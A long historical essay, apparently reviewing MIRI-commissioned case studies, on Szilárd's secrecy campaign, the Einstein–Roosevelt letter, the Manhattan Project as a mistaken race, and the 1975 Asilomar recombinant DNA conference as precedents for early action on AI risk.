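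Hanle corrected Bothe's error in April 1941, when he found boron in the carbon sample. The German army reviewed the project in February 1942 and acknowledged in its report that the sample had contained boron, but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon.

Part of the older story still holds. Fermi's withheld figure for pure carbon was 3.0 millibarns, close to the true value, though Park and colleagues think he got there through an experimental error. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist on the German project, had predicted the same figure. If Bothe had seen Fermi's figure in print, he would have had good reason to suspect his graphite rather than carbon, and the Germans, like the Americans, might have looked for a purer supply, starting in early 1941. But it is hard to see where they would have found clean coke, and they might even have wasted effort on graphite that they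 could have spent on heavy water. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, EPJ's own summary, goes too far in saying that similar tests dissuaded both Bothe and Fermi from using graphite, since the Americans kept working on it.

### Whether secrecy slowed Germany

Keeping the other results secret also seems to have made little difference to Germany. Ord notes that German physicists thought of plutonium independently in July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilárd. Published results did not always help rivals. Soviet physicists reported in the *Physical Review* in 1940 that graphite was a good moderator, but nobody who needed the information appears to have noticed. McMillan and Abelson's paper seems to have been overlooked too.

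Secrecy may have held back the Soviet Union more, since its physicists learned about plutonium only through spies in 1943. But in 1940 they had noticed that the names of prominent American scientists were disappearing from the journals, and inferred from this that the United States was working on a bomb.

According to MIRI, Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Work by Park and colleagues ten years later strengthens the case that other reasons held Germany back. Germany's problems went well beyond graphite. Its physicists mostly arranged their uranium in layers and did not try the more efficient lattice of separate lumps until February 1945. The army had given up the project in 1942 because it did not expect results soon enough to affect the war.

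The first half of the verdict also seems right. In 1940 Szilárd could not have known that Germany would lack clean coke or that its army would lose interest, and a competent rival could have used the results he wanted to withhold. But the precaution also hindered the Allies. French physicists who had fled to England were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice until the Americans told them otherwise.

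## The letter from Einstein and Szilárd to Roosevelt

After the French results appeared and his first attempt at secrecy failed, Szilárd turned to the American government. Pegram had already arranged for Fermi to speak to navy officials in March 1939. According to Smyth, the navy expressed interest and asked for further news, but did nothing else. In July Szilárd and Wigner went to see Albert Einstein, whose name would be harder to ignore, and the visit led to a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. The letter is Szilárd's best-known effort, and people often credit it with starting the project that built the atomic bomb, but like the secrecy campaign, it was not early action in MIRI's sense.

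### What Einstein asked for

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium soon. He thought bombs were conceivable but less certain. A single bomb carried into a port by boat might destroy the whole port, but it might well be too heavy for an aircraft. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American experiments.

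Einstein suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to stay in touch with the physicists, keep government departments informed and look into the supply of uranium ore. This person could also raise money for experiments from private donors and borrow equipment from industrial laboratories. Einstein did not ask the government to build a bomb, or even to pay for the research.

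Szilárd gave the letter to Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt's, who had to wait more than two months for an appointment. Gosling (2010) writes in *The Manhattan Project* that Sachs explained the main points to Roosevelt on 11 October 1939. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but Sachs came back for breakfast the next morning and persuaded him. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Roosevelt called in his aide, General Edwin "Pa" Watson, and said, "Pa! This requires action!"

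### What the committee did and spent

Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium made up of Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the army and navy. It first met on 21 October, and its guests included Szilárd, Wigner, Teller and Sachs.

Five days later Szilárd sent Briggs a proposal, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (Szilard 1939), for a pile of about 100 tons of graphite with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide embedded in it. He admitted that nobody could yet predict whether it would work. The committee recommended buying four tons of graphite, enough to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons but not to build the pile. It also recommended 50 tons of uranium oxide, but only if the first experiments went well, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*.

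The money came slowly. In February 1940 the army and navy gave Fermi's group at Columbia $6,000, less than Szilárd had wanted in the mid-1930s to test the elements one by one. When the committee next met, in late April, it knew that a large part of a Berlin research institute had been turned over to uranium research, but it still made no definite recommendations.

In June 1940 Roosevelt put the committee under the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), headed by Vannevar Bush, an engineer who was organising American science for war. Briggs stayed on as chairman. In deference to the army and navy, Bush excluded foreign-born scientists from membership, including Szilárd, whose letter had helped to create the committee. That same month, a group of advisers that included Szilárd asked for about $140,000 for the graphite and uranium work. Columbia got a contract for $40,000 in November.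 Until then, Smyth reports, the project had spent only about $3,200 of the original $6,000.

By November 1941 the NDRC had approved about $300,000 for 16 uranium projects and several million dollars for a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### The case against the letter's importance

In the popular account, the letter led directly to the bomb. Time describes Einstein signing it and adds, "Thus the Manhattan Project was born." *What if Einstein had not sent the letter to Roosevelt?* (Santos, 2023) dates the project's formal beginning to the day Roosevelt learned of the letter, and imagines a world in which the letter was never sent and Nazi rule spreads.

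This is right only if Roosevelt's committee depended on the letter and the bomb project depended on the committee. Wellerstein doubts both. On the first, he told Grace that a similar committee would probably have formed anyway, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already looking into fission, and certainly by the time Bush's organisation existed. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), he adds that Roosevelt had heard about fission before he saw the letter.

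The committee's job was to pay for experiments that would show whether reactors or bombs were feasible in time for the war. By early 1941 it had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. Wellerstein thinks that without further action, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

A British report changed the American view. After Peierls and Frisch reported their calculation of the critical mass, the British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate. Its members began "with more skepticism than belief", but by July 1941 they had concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *MAUD Committee Report* (1941) also gives their estimates that a plant costing about £5 million could make three bombs a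 month and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

Briggs received the report and, according to Ord, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and won over Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Smyth writes that Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, informally saw a draft of the report that summer, so Briggs was not the only channel.

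Seeing a draft does not seem to have been enough to persuade Conant. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2014) quotes him telling colleagues in September 1941 that he had argued for putting the uranium project "in wraps for the duration of the war". Now that they had brought him plans for a definite weapon, he said, America had to make it first. So three months before the United States entered the war, one of the two men in charge of its military research had wanted to shelve the subject. This is strong evidence that the committee's work had not put the country on course for a bomb.

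Conant received the official British report on 3 October. Six days later Bush took its findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible but to come back before starting production. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* notes that Bush did not wait for an American review still under way. In December Bush put the work under his own supervision, and a year later the army took it over. Bush (1942), in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, also dates his efforts to speed up the work from the October meeting. By Ord's figures, US spending also rose sharply, from about $15 million in the first three years to $1.8 billion in the last three.

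Grace reached much the same conclusion as Wellerstein. According to MIRI's summary, the letter prompted Roosevelt to create the committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein suggests that the popular account survives partly because the government encouraged it. Officials inserted the letter into many early copies of Smyth's report, and few people would object to a bomb that a famous pacifist had thought necessary.

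### The best case for the letter

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says there is "no doubt" that the letter was vital, but its evidence is mainly that the committee came before the larger project, which does not show that one caused the other. Gosling is more careful and calls Roosevelt's approval of uranium research the first of many decisions.

A better argument that the letter mattered is that, as Wellerstein concedes, the committee involved several scientists who might otherwise have been tied up in other war work. These scientists were hard to replace. Fermi and Szilárd went on to build the first reactor, and Wigner and Teller kept advising the committee after Bush reorganised it. Szilárd seems unlikely to have dropped the chain reaction, since he had already pursued it for six years without official help. Fermi is more likely to have gone to other work, because he thought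 bombs were a remote possibility.

The early money also bought graphite for the Columbia group, which was useful because the American route to plutonium was a graphite reactor. The British could not have supplied this work because they had decided to concentrate on uranium-235. But even a long delay to the reactor might not have delayed the first bomb. As Ord notes, the Americans pursued uranium-235 and plutonium in parallel and finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of each other. Without the Columbia work, the United States might have had one atomic bomb in August 1945 instead of several.

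Another argument is that the Americans were getting more serious before the British report arrived. In the spring of 1941 Briggs asked for an outside review, and the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton. That May, Compton urged a more intensive effort in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, and in July the NDRC approved another $267,000. In November Compton's committee, which had not seen the British report, reported that a bomb was feasible. Smyth therefore calls the two assessments independent, which is a little too strong. Bush and Conant had asked for the November study partly because they knew the British were optimistic, and Lawrence, who had talked to Oliphant, was on the committee.

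Wellerstein seems right about the overall timing, but his claim that a similar committee would have formed anyway is weaker for 1939 than for 1940, because the armed forces had shown little enthusiasm before Sachs saw Roosevelt. If nothing would have happened without the letter until Bush's organisation appeared, the letter gained the physicists about eight months and $6,000. It may even have delayed them, if Briggs's slowness with the British report held up their work.

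Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. The letter mattered less if the Naval Research Laboratory had plans and a budget for fission in the autumn of 1939, and more if Columbia was about to move Fermi to other work or could not have bought graphite without the government. It would also help to know how far Compton's committee relied on measurements that Briggs had paid for. The British programme already provides a rough comparison, since it reached a firmer conclusion sooner and without any influence from Einstein's letter.

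### Racing for the weapon

Szilárd had spent years trying to stop knowledge of the bomb from spreading. With the letter, he tried to reduce the same danger by helping the United States develop the technology, so that Germany would not be the only country to have it. If Germany was close to a bomb, an American one might deter Hitler from using it, but otherwise the Americans would be bringing a terrible weapon into the world sooner than necessary. Germany turned out to be far behind. According to Time, Einstein later regretted the letter and said in 1947 that he would not have acted if he had known the Germans would fail.

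In 2022 Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, used the Manhattan Project as an example of a mistaken race. He argued that brilliant, well-meaning people had believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy and had pressed for a crash programme when the enemy was not running one. Germany decided against one in 1942, and Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan did not attempt one during the war, so Belfield thinks the natural course was not to pursue one. He thinks the American project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and suggests that countries might have found it easier to agree on controls if the weapons had arrived only after Stalin's death in 1953.

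His other main example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four, while the United States had about 40. Belfield fears that researchers could make the same mistake about advanced AI by backing a crash programme against a rival that isn't racing.

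The estimate of a decade is speculative. In peacetime, the cost of a bomb would have been harder to justify, but the MAUD Committee expected governments to want one anyway, because "no nation would care to risk being caught without a weapon" so decisive. Belfield's argument fits the events of 1941 better than it fits the letter. If Wellerstein is right that the letter hardly affected the timing, Einstein had little to regret. The advocacy that mattered came from Oliphant, Lawrence, Compton and Bush. They feared Germany, but the MAUD report had also given them reason to think a bomb could decide the war.

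One can object to Belfield that the scientists could not have known. Their fear was reasonable in 1939, since the German army already had an office working on fission, and Germany had still not given up in October 1941, when Bush went to Roosevelt. Belfield accepts much of this and says the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew. In a later article with Christian Ruhl for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), he adds that a sprint is not always mistaken, or always dangerous when it is. He and Ruhl advise gathering intelligence vigorously and assessing it soberly before joining a race.

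It is doubtful that better intelligence would have stopped the Manhattan Project. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that by the summer of 1942 the British had good evidence that the German work was only exploratory, but did not share it. An informant at the Norwegian heavy-water plant had told them that its output went to only two addresses, a research institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. But heavy water is used in reactors, and a uranium-235 bomb does not need it. The MAUD Committee had already warned that the Germans might have realised this. Small deliveries of heavy water therefore could not rule out a hidden plant for separating uranium.

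Preston (2017) describes Allied intelligence as fragmentary and says the Allies did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered. *The Manhattan Project* credits the discovery to the Alsos mission, an Allied team that followed the armies into Europe to investigate German science. The team found that the German programme had never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942.

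Ignorance therefore excuses starting the bomb project but not continuing it. Late in 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, concluded that Germany had abandoned its project and asked to go home to Britain. Other scientists there had much the same information, but he was the only one to resign for that reason. Szilárd, who worked in Chicago, also stayed on. By 1945 he feared what the United States would do with its bomb more than he feared a German one. That July he circulated a petition asking the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused to surrender.

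## The Asilomar conference of 1975 and how far it resembles preparing for AI

MIRI's other long report concerns biologists who agreed in 1974 to stop some of their own experiments because they feared creating dangerous germs. They had almost no precedent. Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010) identifies the closest one as the physicists' agreement in 1940 to withhold papers on fission. The biologists' moratorium led to the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they worked out how to resume most of the research. Unlike Szilárd in 1934, they had the support of the leaders of their field, and they were worried about experiments they could already do.

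### The experiment Berg planned

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a virus to carry genes into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, began a related project to put SV40's genes into the bacterium *E. coli*. Yi (2025) explains in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz planned to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. The bacteria would make many copies of the virus's genes as they multiplied, and she could then return the genes to animal cells to find out what each one did.

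In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, objected at once, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped and settled in people, they might spread cancer-causing genes through the population. Most biologists thought that Stanford's strain, which had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, could no longer survive outside them. But it might pass the plasmid to a hardier strain before it died.

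Pollack telephoned Berg on 28 June. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes him as later calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because it would be a disaster if one of the agents in use turned out to cause human cancer. Berg was annoyed and at first saw no real danger, but he consulted colleagues and called off the experiment in early 1972. Mertz also told him that she would not go on with it. His group still joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in 1972, but did not put the result into bacteria. (Grace's summary of events reads as if Pollack objected only after this molecule existed.)

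### From the Gordon Conference to the moratorium

Berg's method took several enzymes and a lot of skill, so few people were likely to copy it. About a year later his laboratory found a much easier one. Berg told Grace that the work "could literally be a high school science experiment". An enzyme called EcoRI cuts the two strands of DNA at slightly different points and leaves a short single-stranded tail on each piece. The tails all match, so pieces from any two organisms will stick together, and a second enzyme seals the join.

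In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, described experiments of this kind at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small scientific meeting in New Hampshire. One listener remarked that researchers could now put together any DNAs they wanted. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the hazards. Those present voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them, and a smaller majority voted to publish the request. In the letter, which *Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017) reproduces, Singer and Söll acknowledged that nobody had established any hazard, but wrote that "prudence suggests that the potential hazard be seriously considered".

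The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. In a letter published that July, its members asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins;
- joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

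They asked for caution, but not a halt, over a third type, putting animal DNA into bacteria, though Grace counts all three as delayed. They admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for the following year.

Nobody could enforce the moratorium, and the committee was unsure whether other scientists would respect it. Baltimore knows of no violation except in the Soviet Union. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council essentially banned the same experiments. One company shipped its enzymes with a notice forbidding their use in the work the committee wanted deferred.

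### What the conference recommended

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. They argued intensely over which experiments were dangerous. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested grading experiments by risk, so they no longer had to choose between allowing everything and banning everything. On the last evening, lawyers explained what might happen to scientists whose experiments harmed the public, and according to Berg some of the audience "blanched".

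The organisers wrote a statement overnight. They expected to lose a vote on it and hoped to avoid one, but Sydney Brenner, who was also an organiser, asked for a vote. No more than five or six people voted against any part of the statement.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* is based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. It sets out four levels of containment, each including the precautions of the levels below it.

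| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
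| Moderate | Putting the DNA of an animal virus into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

Brenner suggested the weakened bacteria. One way to make them is to disable a gene they need to produce some nutrient, so that they starve unless someone supplies it. This adds a great deal to physical containment, because both barriers have to fail before anyone is in danger. If, say, one bacterium in a million escapes and one in a million of those can survive outside, only one in a trillion is a threat. The organisers warned scientists to test the weakened strains before relying on them.

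Under these rules, Mertz could have done her experiment in a moderate-risk laboratory once suitable bacteria existed. The organisers wanted some other experiments to wait, even in the best laboratories. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria whose products might be harmful.

The NIH turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines. When its advisory committee produced a draft in mid-1975 that looked weaker than what the conference had agreed, Berg and many other biologists protested, and the committee tightened it that December. The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. It had no legal power to regulate research, but it could make compliance a condition of its grants, which few American biologists could do without. Companies could still ignore the guidelines.

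### How new the danger was, and how hard to judge

Grace concluded that Asilomar resembles present work on AI risk fairly closely in four of the six characteristics, but differs in scientific concern and early action. The resemblance is a little weaker than this suggests.

The danger was moderately novel. Biologists knew a lot about germs, but these would be new ones, built from a narrow range of ingredients such as cancer viruses and gut bacteria. Nature produces few extremely dangerous organisms, but this was only limited reassurance because scientists were making combinations that had perhaps never occurred in nature. However, people had seen what happens when a species arrives from another continent, and microbiologists knew that the mutants they made were usually weak. Grace therefore rates the danger as less novel than that from AI, although biologists in 1975 had not worked out how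 to handle even natural germs safely in the laboratory.

Grace uses several arguments from the time to show that the risk was difficult to judge. Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, reasoned that bacteria in the gut must pick up foreign DNA all the time. If any of the resulting combinations gave them an advantage, it would already be common. New ones from the laboratory should therefore die out, and only laboratory workers would be at risk. This was a good argument if the same combinations had already occurred in nature, but nobody in 1975 could show that they had. Berg told Grace that biologists now know microbes take up foreign DNA constantly, which supports Davis.

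Another dispute concerned a proposal to give *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, the tough material in plants. Its proponent, a scientist named Chakrabarty, hoped that people short of food could then get more calories from plants. Four days after replying to him, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had second thoughts. If bacteria in the gut broke down the roughage that keeps the bowel healthy, more people might get bowel diseases, including cancer. The same property made the bacteria useful and potentially harmful, and estimating the harm required knowledge of diet and disease as well as genetics. Grace thought such questions were about as speculative as those about AI, and neither clearly simpler nor clearly harder.

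### The remedies and the feedback

Most of the remedies were of little use unless the danger was real. The moratorium delayed promising research, and the only reason to weaken bacteria was to stop them from surviving an escape. The conference had some wider value because it also included sessions on the science. The organisers added these partly because they feared a discussion of risks alone would bore people.

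Better laboratory practice was the main exception. The new methods had attracted many biochemists who had never learned to handle germs. They sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth and poured them down the sink. Training them was worthwhile whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Grace found it unclear whether anyone had anticipated this benefit. Singer and Söll probably anticipated part of it, because their letter suggested that the Academy might also consider the risks of preparing ordinary animal viruses on a large scale.

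Grace emphasised that scientists could not safely learn from mistakes, because nobody can recall a germ once it has spread. She looked for another source of feedback, something they could measure as climate scientists measure carbon dioxide, and found no strong example. But the *Summary Statement* contains a fairly good one. The organisers asked for research on how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and for ways to monitor their escape. Using harmless strains, scientists could learn how well containment worked without waiting for an epidemic, though not how dangerous a given new organism was.

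The characteristic also covers whether the response was a single attempt, which Asilomar's was not. The organisers called their risk ratings interim and proposed annual workshops to reassess them, and the NIH has since revised its guidelines nearly 30 times. On this characteristic, Asilomar is a poor match for an effort that has only one chance to succeed.

### Who was worried

Leading scientists started and ran the effort. Three of the five organisers, Berg, Brenner and David Baltimore, later won Nobel Prizes. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, says the list of signers of the moratorium letter "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". It included Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, whose experiments had caused much of the alarm.

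Some eminent scientists disagreed. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the letter but soon changed his mind. At the end of the conference he, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers. Cohen later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak, so there may have been more disagreement than the lopsided vote suggests. Even so, these scientists did not need outsiders to persuade them that the subject was serious. Grace wrote that AI researchers, by contrast, rarely led the work on AI risk, which was truer in 2015 than it is now.

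Concern among experts probably made the rest much easier. Berg's committee could ask colleagues for a moratorium because its members were making the same sacrifice themselves. When Szilárd asked physicists for secrecy in 1935, he lacked the committee members' standing and had no result of his own that others wanted to publish.

### Why Asilomar was not early action

Grace looked for signs that the conference had dealt with some risks fifteen or more years away as well as immediate ones, since a conference about an entire new technology might well have done so.

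Baltimore told Grace that people at the conference spent little time on dangers five or more years away, because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered some discussion of the longer term, but it was about benefits, such as gene therapy and crops that would need no nitrogen fertiliser. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who entered the field around that time but did not attend, doubted that anyone there had worried much about risks decades ahead. Krimsky, a critic, reached a similar view and complained that the participants considered only the hazards of experiments they wanted to do.

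The interviews took place about forty years after the event, and Church's impression is second-hand, but the 1975 documents are consistent with both. All four levels of containment applied to experiments that scientists could already do. The organisers began even the section on experiments to defer by calling them "feasible". They wrote one sentence about serious problems that might arise "in the longer term" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture.

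Grace checked how distant those problems were likely to have seemed. Eli Lilly, a major insulin producer, had sent someone to the conference because it hoped to make insulin with altered bacteria, and such insulin was in clinical trials by 1980. One working group also discussed the long-term aim of putting new genes into animal cells, but researchers had already produced an animal containing foreign DNA in 1973, so neither risk was close to fifteen years away.

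The participants also generally expected to relax the rules as they learned more, which suggests they were not preparing for a worse danger later. This evidence is weak, since they left room to tighten the rules too, but people preparing for such a danger would probably have said so.

### Weapons and human genetic engineering

The organisers left out the dangers most likely to lie far in the future. Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of recombinant DNA in weapons. He thought the first involved so many values and political motives that it would confuse the technical discussion. Berg told Grace that the scientists felt they had no control over weapons and little useful to say about them.

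They also thought it was too soon to discuss such applications. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, explain that time was short and that the applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent". In 2004 Berg wrote that the organisers had expected others to deal with these issues "as they became imminent and estimable". Leaving them for later was reasonable for a three-day meeting on urgent questions, but it is close to the opposite of early action. In 1978 Singer called predicting the dates of particular scientific advances "a foolish exercise doomed to failure", so she seems to have objected to long-range forecasting in general.

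The working group on plasmids raised the subject of weapons anyway, writing that military use was perhaps the greatest danger of all and urging countries to ban it by treaty. After the conference, Baltimore asked the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency whether the existing convention on biological weapons already banned it. Church thinks the participants should have been considering deliberate misuse. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent, and believes he would have helped the others understand the threat. Nobody seems to have recorded when they expected such weapons, so these small steps can't be counted as early action either.

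Altering human genes would have been a closer parallel to preparing for AI, but the organisers set the subject aside. Baltimore mentions a meeting on gene editing in December 2015, forty years later. If the organisers had prepared for gene editing in 1975 and expected it to take roughly that long, Asilomar would have been a very useful case for MIRI.

### Foresight without a long lead

Asilomar deserves its reputation for foresight, within limits. Before anyone had been hurt, the scientists gave up experiments they badly wanted to do because of a risk that nobody had demonstrated. That risk turned out to be close to nonexistent. But acting before any harm occurs can still mean acting only months ahead of it. Proposition P is about steering distant events, and Asilomar offers almost no evidence on whether people can do that.

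The guidelines have lasted for decades in some form, which may be another reason the conference looks far-sighted. Grace points out that a rule can work for a long time even if nobody designed it for a distant danger. The NIH also relaxed the guidelines as fears faded, and by 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

There was also little warning that the technology was coming. Grace found no evidence that anyone had foreseen it many years ahead, and Baltimore said that it took him completely by surprise. Yi shows that at least one person, Peter Lobban, a graduate student in Berg's department, did foresee it. In November 1969 he proposed joining genes from different organisms and growing them in bacteria, which could then manufacture human hormones. But this was less than four years before Boyer's talk, and Lobban was proposing a use for the technique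 rather than warning of a danger.

Pollack gave the first warning that had much effect, when the experiment he objected to was already under way. To meet MIRI's threshold, someone would have had to start work on the problem by about 1956, three years after Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA.

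## What the Asilomar conference achieved

The cancer epidemic that Pollack feared never happened. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without one documented hazard to public health. Accidents are still possible in principle. For example, Church told Grace about researchers who altered a mousepox virus, expecting to make it milder, but made it deadlier. But a dangerous germ also has to escape and survive in the wild, and Church doubts that bacteria carrying genes from Berg's monkey virus would have done so.

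Deliberate misuse was a more serious danger. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar took part in it. The organisers had excluded weapons from the agenda, so they had not tried to reduce this risk.

Berg told Grace that the members of his committee thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero. Grace therefore rates their forecasts as fairly good, though not as good as those of people who thought the risk was even smaller.

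### Whether they should have known better

Scientists still disagree about whether the fears were reasonable in 1975. Watson came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. In Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Boyer says everyone perhaps overreacted somewhat, and Cohen says the concerns were "coming out of thin air". Berg conceded that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but thought caution was sensible because they had no data. In 1977 he told a television interviewer that speaking out had been right "in that time and place" (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*).

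Grace suspects that these people are not all answering the same question. Some may mean that scientists reasoned badly from what they knew, and others may mean that the scientists should have found out more. She also doubts that hindsight makes today's scientists better judges of the reasoning, because biologists have mostly gained facts about DNA since 1975. She tentatively sides with the majority at the time, who thought the concern was worth acting on. Their view is weak evidence, since the organisers chose some participants partly because those participants were worried. But most participants wanted to do the experiments, so they had a reason to play down the danger.

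Some of the earliest decisions rested on a standard that no experiment could meet. Berg writes that he put off his work until he could be sure the risk was nonexistent. Mertz recalled deciding that even one chance in 10³⁰ of something dangerous was too much for her to be responsible for. Suppose the disaster would have killed all four billion people then alive. At one chance in 10³⁰, the expected loss is 4 × 10⁻²¹ lives, which is no reason to give up anything. At one chance in a million, it is 4,000 lives, which would justify a pause of some months, even though the pause would almost certainly prove unnecessary.

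Nobody in 1975 could say which of these figures was nearer the truth, and finding out was difficult. According to Krimsky, the few risk experiments the NIH later sponsored left some of the core questions open. The pause therefore looks like a reasonable gamble. The conference also improved on the earlier standard by matching precautions to an estimated risk instead of waiting for proof of safety. Still, the pause set some laboratories back considerably. Watson said his own experiments started about two years late.

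### How well people kept to the rules

The organisers met their immediate aims. Even Western scientists who thought the moratorium foolish seem to have followed it, and the guidelines that came after it became almost impossible to avoid. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH then supplied more than 90 per cent of research funding. Two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, also made their grants conditional on compliance.

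By Baltimore's account, every company followed the guidelines, although many people had expected companies to be the weak point because the NIH could not bind them. Berg thinks companies followed the guidelines more closely than almost any university did. Their factories and laboratories were in ordinary neighbourhoods, and he supposes residents would have picketed and closed them if the companies had ignored the rules. Companies could also afford better facilities than universities.

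Grace adds a caution about this good record. She chose which actions to assess because they had turned out to be important, and such actions tend to have worked.

### If the germs had been dangerous

Compliance with a rule does not show that the rule would have prevented a disaster. Grace considers what would have happened if the experiments had looked as they did in 1975 but had been about as dangerous as anyone thought plausible.

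In her example, a germ escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and elaborate precautions halve the chance of escape. If the germ gives people a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, from twelve outbreaks a year to six. If it would immediately destroy civilisation, only the first escape matters, and the precautions delay it on average by one month, from one month to two.

The precautions would have to be far stronger to help much against the deadly germ. They would have to make escapes 1,200 times rarer to raise the average wait for an outbreak to a hundred years. Coats, gloves and better habits could hardly do this, but weakened bacteria might, because an escape is harmless if the bacteria soon die. The average wait would be about 83 years if one escape in a thousand led to an outbreak, and about 83,000 years if only one in a million did.

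So a great deal depended on how weak the bacteria were, and they were hardier than their designers believed. Scientists expected them to starve outside the laboratory for lack of a nutrient, but wild *E. coli* in sewers and intestines make that nutrient and release it when they break open. Church and his colleagues found that the disabled strains survived when mixed with broken wild bacteria. Church had a stake in this result, since his group had developed a rival method of disabling bacteria, but the explanation is simple and plausible.

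Grace concludes that the precautions would have helped somewhat, but that nobody knows whether they would have helped enough. She suggests looking at how often harmless organisms escaped in the years after the conference. That might be hard to establish because, as Krimsky points out, laboratories had no programmes to check whether their organisms had infected staff.

### If the research had looked more dangerous

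Grace also asks what the scientists would have done if the experiments had looked much more dangerous. They could have moved many experiments up a level of containment, and they had already agreed to defer a few, but they had no stricter level for work already at the highest one. If the whole field had looked too dangerous, they would have had to stop it indefinitely, and Grace is unsure that they could have brought themselves to do that.

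There are good reasons for doubt. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the conference, remembers a queue for the only payphone after every session. He eavesdropped and heard scientists tell colleagues at home about the latest results and say they should get started as soon as the caller returned. Some participants opposed any limit on research on principle. Watson later argued that nobody knows the jungle is dangerous until a tiger eats someone, so people should go ahead until they run into trouble.

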